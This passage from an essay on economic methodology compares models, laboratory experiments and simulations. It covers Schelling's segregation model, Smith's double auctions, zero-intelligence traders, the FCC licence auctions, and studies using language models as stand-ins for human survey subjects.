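Davis and colleagues say that economists who study racial sorting have overwhelmingly ignored such spillovers. They put both of Schelling's theories into a single model of how households choose where to live, simulated it, and examined data from more than 100 American metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. They treat the checkerboard much as Alexandrova recommends, as a source of causal claims that researchers have to check in actual places. This approach can help show which of Schelling's processes operates, but it is less suited to showing that the preferences behind that process are mild, because people with strong preferences would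 also care about the next street.

Even if a cause certainly operated, we can also ask how much it explains. Morgan (2014), in *What if?*, describes a famous attempt to measure this. Historians had long thought railways indispensable to the growth of the United States. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked what the economy of 1890 would have been like without them. He limited the question to the cost of moving corn, wheat, pork and beef to market by water and cart, which still meant working out routes from 4.5 million farms. He concluded that without railways the country would have been only 2.8% poorer.

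Fogel thought even this was too high. Without railways, people would have settled in other places and dug more canals, so he designed 5,022 miles of waterways they could have built. His answer depends on how reasonable these imaginary canals are. But the farms, rivers and freight costs in his invented country were real, so historians could treat 2.8% as a claim about the actual United States and dispute it.

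Morgan thinks that economists get from their models to the world by asking "what if", though playing with a model by its own rules yields truths only about the model. For Schelling's checkerboard model, the corresponding question is how segregated Detroit would be if its residents had been indifferent to colour but its incomes, landlords and history of discrimination had stayed the same. The model can't be used to answer this, because Schelling left all three out.

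## Simulated and human subjects on the same social question

A small market can be rerun with different traders, whereas the history of Detroit can't be rerun with residents who don't care about skin colour. Economists have put people and computer programs into the same market under the same rules, so we can ask which they learned more from.

### People in a double auction

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reports on ten laboratory markets, the earliest from 1955. Like Chamberlin in his classroom market, he gave each buyer and seller a card with a private number that limited the price they could agree to. But Smith's buyers and sellers traded in public instead of bargaining in pairs. Anyone could call out a bid or an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a *double auction*. After five to ten minutes Smith closed the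 market, then reopened it with the same cards.

The cards alone don't guarantee a sensible outcome. In the first experiment, the buyers' and sellers' numbers both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. As Smith points out, every buyer could have traded with the seller who held the same number, making eleven trades from which nobody gained anything. Price theory predicts only six trades, at $2.00, between the buyers with the highest numbers and the sellers with the lowest. Those trades produce a total gain of $7.50, the most this market allows. *Allocative efficiency* is the share of the largest possible gain that the traders achieve, so it would be 0% for the eleven trades and 100% for the six.

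In most of the experiments, prices moved towards the predicted level. In the seventh, the predicted price was $3.40, and the average price per period rose from $2.12 to $2.91, $3.23, $3.32, $3.33 and $3.34 over six periods. Smith thought traders learned from earlier trading. He wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium "only through some learning mechanism of this kind".

### Traders with no strategy

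It is hard to test that belief on people. An experimenter can use the four conditions that Smith later listed to give subjects a motive, but not to take one away. People in a market will notice prices and want a profit whatever they are told, whereas a programmer can create simulated subjects that do neither.

Shyam Sunder did this almost by accident. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that many people blamed the stock market crash of 1987 on trading by computer programs. He was sceptical, and designed a course at Carnegie Mellon in which students wrote such programs and ran them against each other. The students asked him to enter one of his own, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the good's value to it. These *zero-intelligence*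 traders avoided losses, but they had no memory and did not try to maximise their profit.

In 1993 Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of simulated random traders, those who avoided losses and those who were free to make them, in five markets that differed in supply and demand. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, gives the students' efficiency as close to 99%. The random traders who avoided losses achieved between 97.1% and 99.9%, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). Those who could make a loss achieved around 90% or less.

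Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a mistake. They spent months checking their programs and data, and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15, from three trades. Traders can all avoid losses and still fall short of it. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, the total gain is only 5.

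But in a double auction only the highest bid and the lowest offer count at any moment. Suppose one buyer values the good at 10 and another values it at 4, and each bids at random between 0 and that value. The first will outbid the second 80% of the time. Low-cost sellers have the same advantage over high-cost ones. The traders with the most to gain therefore tend to trade with each other early and leave, and those who remain have few profitable trades to make.

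Economists learned more from this simulation than from Smith's markets about whether a double auction needs clever traders to be efficient. They already knew that markets with human traders were efficient, but those traders were all trying to make money, so nobody could tell how much that contributed to the efficiency. Roush considers it an advantage of experiments that their samples include features nobody has described, but here the researchers needed to remove those features.

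The simulation still depended on people. Gode and Sunder took the auction and the private values from Smith's work, and they needed results from human traders to compare with the simulated ones. Without them, they would have known that random traders can be efficient, but not that students do only slightly better.

They used the same method in 2004 to reinterpret an older experiment. In 1981 Smith and Arlington Williams had imposed price limits that still allowed the equilibrium price, such as a ceiling slightly above it. In theory such a limit should change nothing, but it changed how people traded, and economists assumed that the traders were adjusting their strategies. Ladley reports that five of the seven effects also appeared with random traders, who have no strategy to adjust. A ceiling rules out sellers' highest offers, which can lower the average price even if no trader changes strategy.

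### What the critics took back

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices approach equilibrium without intelligent traders. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that this depends on the shape of the supply and demand curves.

Suppose six buyers each value a good at $150 and ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of $50. Sellers outnumber buyers, so they should undercut one another until the price is close to $50. Now suppose instead that a randomly chosen buyer and seller each name a random price, the buyer between $0 and $150 and the seller between $50 and $200. If the bid is at least as high as the offer, they trade halfway between the two. The bids that lead to a trade average about $117 and the offers about $83, so the average price is $100, twice the equilibrium price. The market is still perfectly efficient, because all six buyers eventually get a unit.

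The criticism therefore weakens the claim about prices much more than the claim about efficiency. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explains that the average price matches the equilibrium price when the possible trading prices are spread evenly on both sides of it. Gode and Sunder had mistaken a feature of the markets they chose for a feature of double auctions in general.

Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that random traders' prices don't settle even in favourable markets. In their simulations of random traders, the standard deviation of prices within a period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with people. With programs that learned from earlier bids and offers which prices others would accept, it was 1.74. People's prices also settle from one period to the next, as in Smith's seventh experiment, whereas random traders learn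 nothing between periods. Smith seems to have been right that prices need some kind of learning to settle, but the goods can reach the people who value them most without it.

Cliff and Bruten made their traders slightly smarter. Each one has a target profit margin and adjusts it in response to what others bid, offer and accept. For example, a seller raises its price after a sale above that price. Prices in these markets were much closer to those in markets with people.

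That doesn't make each program a good model of a person. Cliff describes a 2001 contest in which researchers at IBM had people and programs trade with each other. A version of his program earned on average 103% of the profit that theory predicts at equilibrium, while the people earned 88%.

The critics also dispute the name "zero intelligence". Gode and Sunder had called the no-loss rule a budget constraint that the market imposes on its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that a market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but not from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what it is worth. Tubaro likewise argues that avoiding losses takes some rationality, though much less than maximising profit. In Smith's laboratory, the experimenter knew what was written on the traders' cards and could forbid losses, whereas traders on an ordinary exchange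 have to impose the rule on themselves.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result and finds that it also depends on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all the other bids and offers, so the remaining traders had to draw new prices. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that, under suitable rules, a double auction can be efficient if its traders avoid losses, even if they neither learn nor maximise.

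Simulators can't always reduce their reliance on people this far. In some laboratory markets, people pay far more for an asset than it will ever return, and then the price crashes. Ladley describes how John Duffy and Utku Ünver reproduced these bubbles in 2006 with nearly random simulated traders. To do this, they had to make the traders partly follow earlier prices and become less likely to buy as time passed, and they estimated the settings from experiments with people. The simulation shows that these habits could produce a bubble, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the bubbles in the laboratory, because the researchers had fitted the program to those bubbles.

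### Why economic theorists distrust simulation

After months of looking for bugs in their program, Gode and Sunder also worked out a simple case mathematically, with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade and any number of others who ought not to. Sunder reports that expected efficiency never fell below about 80%, even with infinitely many others. They presented their results at a conference only after this work.

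Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, argue that economists generally want this kind of derivation. They searched five leading economics journals for papers with "simulation" in the title and found only 47 in one database and 112 in another. Many of these were about statistical methods, and many dated from the 1960s, when simulation was new.

Lehtinen and Kuorikoski distinguish computation, which uses a computer to solve equations too hard to solve by hand, from simulation, which imitates a process by letting artificial agents interact. Economists readily accepted computation, for example to find the equilibrium of a model economy under a new tax, but they were suspicious of simulations in which the agents follow their own rules and nobody assumes an equilibrium.

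Some of their reasons concern reliability. Few referees check another researcher's code, and two mistakes may cancel out and stay hidden for years. A theorem also states the conditions under which it holds, whereas each run of a program covers only one set of numbers. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski think these problems are real but not serious enough to justify rejecting simulation. A researcher can run a program with many settings, and a table of results that contains the same information as a formula is equally good evidence.

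They therefore suspect a further reason, which is that economists think they understand a result only if they can derive it themselves from a few familiar principles. If a computer derives it, economists feel they have learned a fact but no economics, and they call the program a black box. This complaint differs from the one we might expect after Roush's account of gold foil, where it was useful not to have to know what was inside. The physicists wanted to learn about the inside of a gold atom because it was part of the world, whereas a program contains only what someone has written.

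Economists who insist on solving their equations by hand have to assume that traders are alike, so they can't easily study what happens when traders differ. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski describe a simulated stock market, built by Blake LeBaron, Brian Arthur and Richard Palmer, in which traders kept replacing the forecasting rules that worked worst. When the traders did this slowly, the market behaved much as standard theory predicts, but when they did it quickly, it showed several features of real markets that the theory had trouble explaining, such as long spells of unusually large price changes.

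Still, the history of the random traders gives theorists some support. Gode and Sunder tried five markets and drew too general a conclusion about prices. Cliff and Bruten used a short probability calculation to predict where that conclusion would fail. More simulations might have uncovered the same failures, but only if somebody had thought to try the right markets.

### Selling radio licences

The Federal Communications Commission ran the radio licence auctions that Alexandrova discusses. In *Building Economic Machines*, Guala (2001) looks more closely at how the designers worked. He compares an auction to a machine because rules that work well separately can work badly together.

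Theorists supplied most of the auction's design. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were advising telephone companies, proposed selling many licences at the same time, in rounds, until nobody wanted to raise any bid. This would let companies switch between licences as prices changed. Milgrom and Wilson added an *activity rule*, under which companies that bid too little in the early rounds can bid on fewer licences later. Without this rule, every company might wait to see what the others did.

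But their theory broke down when licences were worth more together than apart. Suppose a national company will pay $10 million for two neighbouring licences but nothing for only one. A local company will pay $6 million for either, and nothing extra for both. The local company will want a licence unless each costs at least $6 million, but then the pair costs at least $12 million and the national company won't buy it. If the local company buys one licence, nobody wants the other, so its price should fall to zero. The local company would then prefer that one, unless the price of its first choice also fell to zero, and at those prices the national company would want both. No pair of prices balances supply and demand, so a theory that predicts prices by looking for such a balance can't predict them in this case.

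In the laboratory, Plott and his colleagues could still find out what people would do. They gave participants values for different combinations of imaginary licences and paid them according to what they won. They also had people bid using the commission's software to look for faults that no economic theory covers.

The auction could not have been run without computers, but they also limited its design. The national company would not have its problem if it could bid for both licences as a package. But ten licences can form 1,023 possible packages, and 99 can form more than 6 × 10²⁹. Finding the best combination of winning bids can therefore take too long to be practical. This was one objection to package bidding, which the commission did not use in 1994. A simulation could not easily have replaced the laboratory either, because nobody knew what rule companies follow when they bid for licences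 that depend on each other.

The first sale, in July 1994, went well. Ten national licences for paging and similar services raised $617 million. The five equivalent licences sold for $80 million each, as they should if bidders can move freely to whichever licence is cheaper.

Companies later found a weakness the designers had not prevented. In an auction in 1996 and 1997, US West and McLeod were competing for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West suddenly bid $313,378 for a licence in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. Most bids were in round thousands, so the last three digits stood out. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding for Rochester. The commission eventually made companies choose from a list of permitted bids. People who come to a laboratory for an afternoon have less time and less reason to invent such a code than companies that meet in one auction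 after another.

The experiment was a better source of knowledge than theory or computation about how people would bid under these rules, though its participants were not telephone companies. Computation was better for the narrower question of whether anyone could work out the winners in time.

### Language models as subjects

A language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, so a researcher can ask it to answer a question as a particular kind of person would without first writing rules for how such people think. This seems to remove the main weakness of programmed subjects, and it raises the question of whether researchers still need human ones.

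Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported the most encouraging early result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the researchers compare their answers. The team gave the same material to GPT-4 and asked it to answer as Americans of various backgrounds. Across 476 effects, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.85, at least as good as for people's forecasts. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in the model's training data, the correlation was 0.90.

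A high correlation means that the model was good at distinguishing larger effects from smaller ones, but the sizes it predicted can still be wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects even though each one is three times too large. GPT-4 did tend to exaggerate the effects.

This matters when a researcher wants to know whether an effect exists. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), in *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management using large language models*, repeated 156 published experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the influence of another. When the original study had found no effect, the models still produced a statistically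 significant one 68% to 83% of the time. They therefore produced significant results about as often when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one. Some of the original studies may have missed a real effect, but probably not most of them.

Models also predict differences between people poorly. In a 2025 "mega-study" of *digital twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a model detailed information about individual members of an American panel. In 19 new studies, they compared each person's answers with those the model gave as that person's twin. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the two averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The personal details did little to improve predictions of the average answer.

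Economic games can be even harder to simulate. In one, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The answers therefore show how many steps ahead people think. In the original experiment, most students chose 17 or 18. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, tried many models and ways of instructing them, and nearly all failed to reproduce the human pattern of answers.

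Researchers can do better by training a model directly on experimental data. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment, and it also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training. It is an unusually clear case of a simulation that depends on experiments, since people had to make those choices before the model could be trained.

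A language model is already useful for questions that would be expensive to put to people. If a health agency has 200 possible messages and can afford to test ten, a model that ranks them roughly correctly will help it choose which ten. Testing those on people will then show whether any of them works and by how much, which the model is much worse at predicting than the ranking.

Whether the model could replace that experiment depends on how closely the new case resembles what people have already written and done. In Roush's terms, its answers are not a sample of the population, although people's writing shaped them. A model trained only on studies of students would probably not have predicted the Machiguenga's low offers, and its answers might have shown no sign of the error.

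The models in these comparisons are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may make fewer of the same mistakes. To test this, researchers need human results that are not in the models' training data, including results from people unlike those in the earlier studies.
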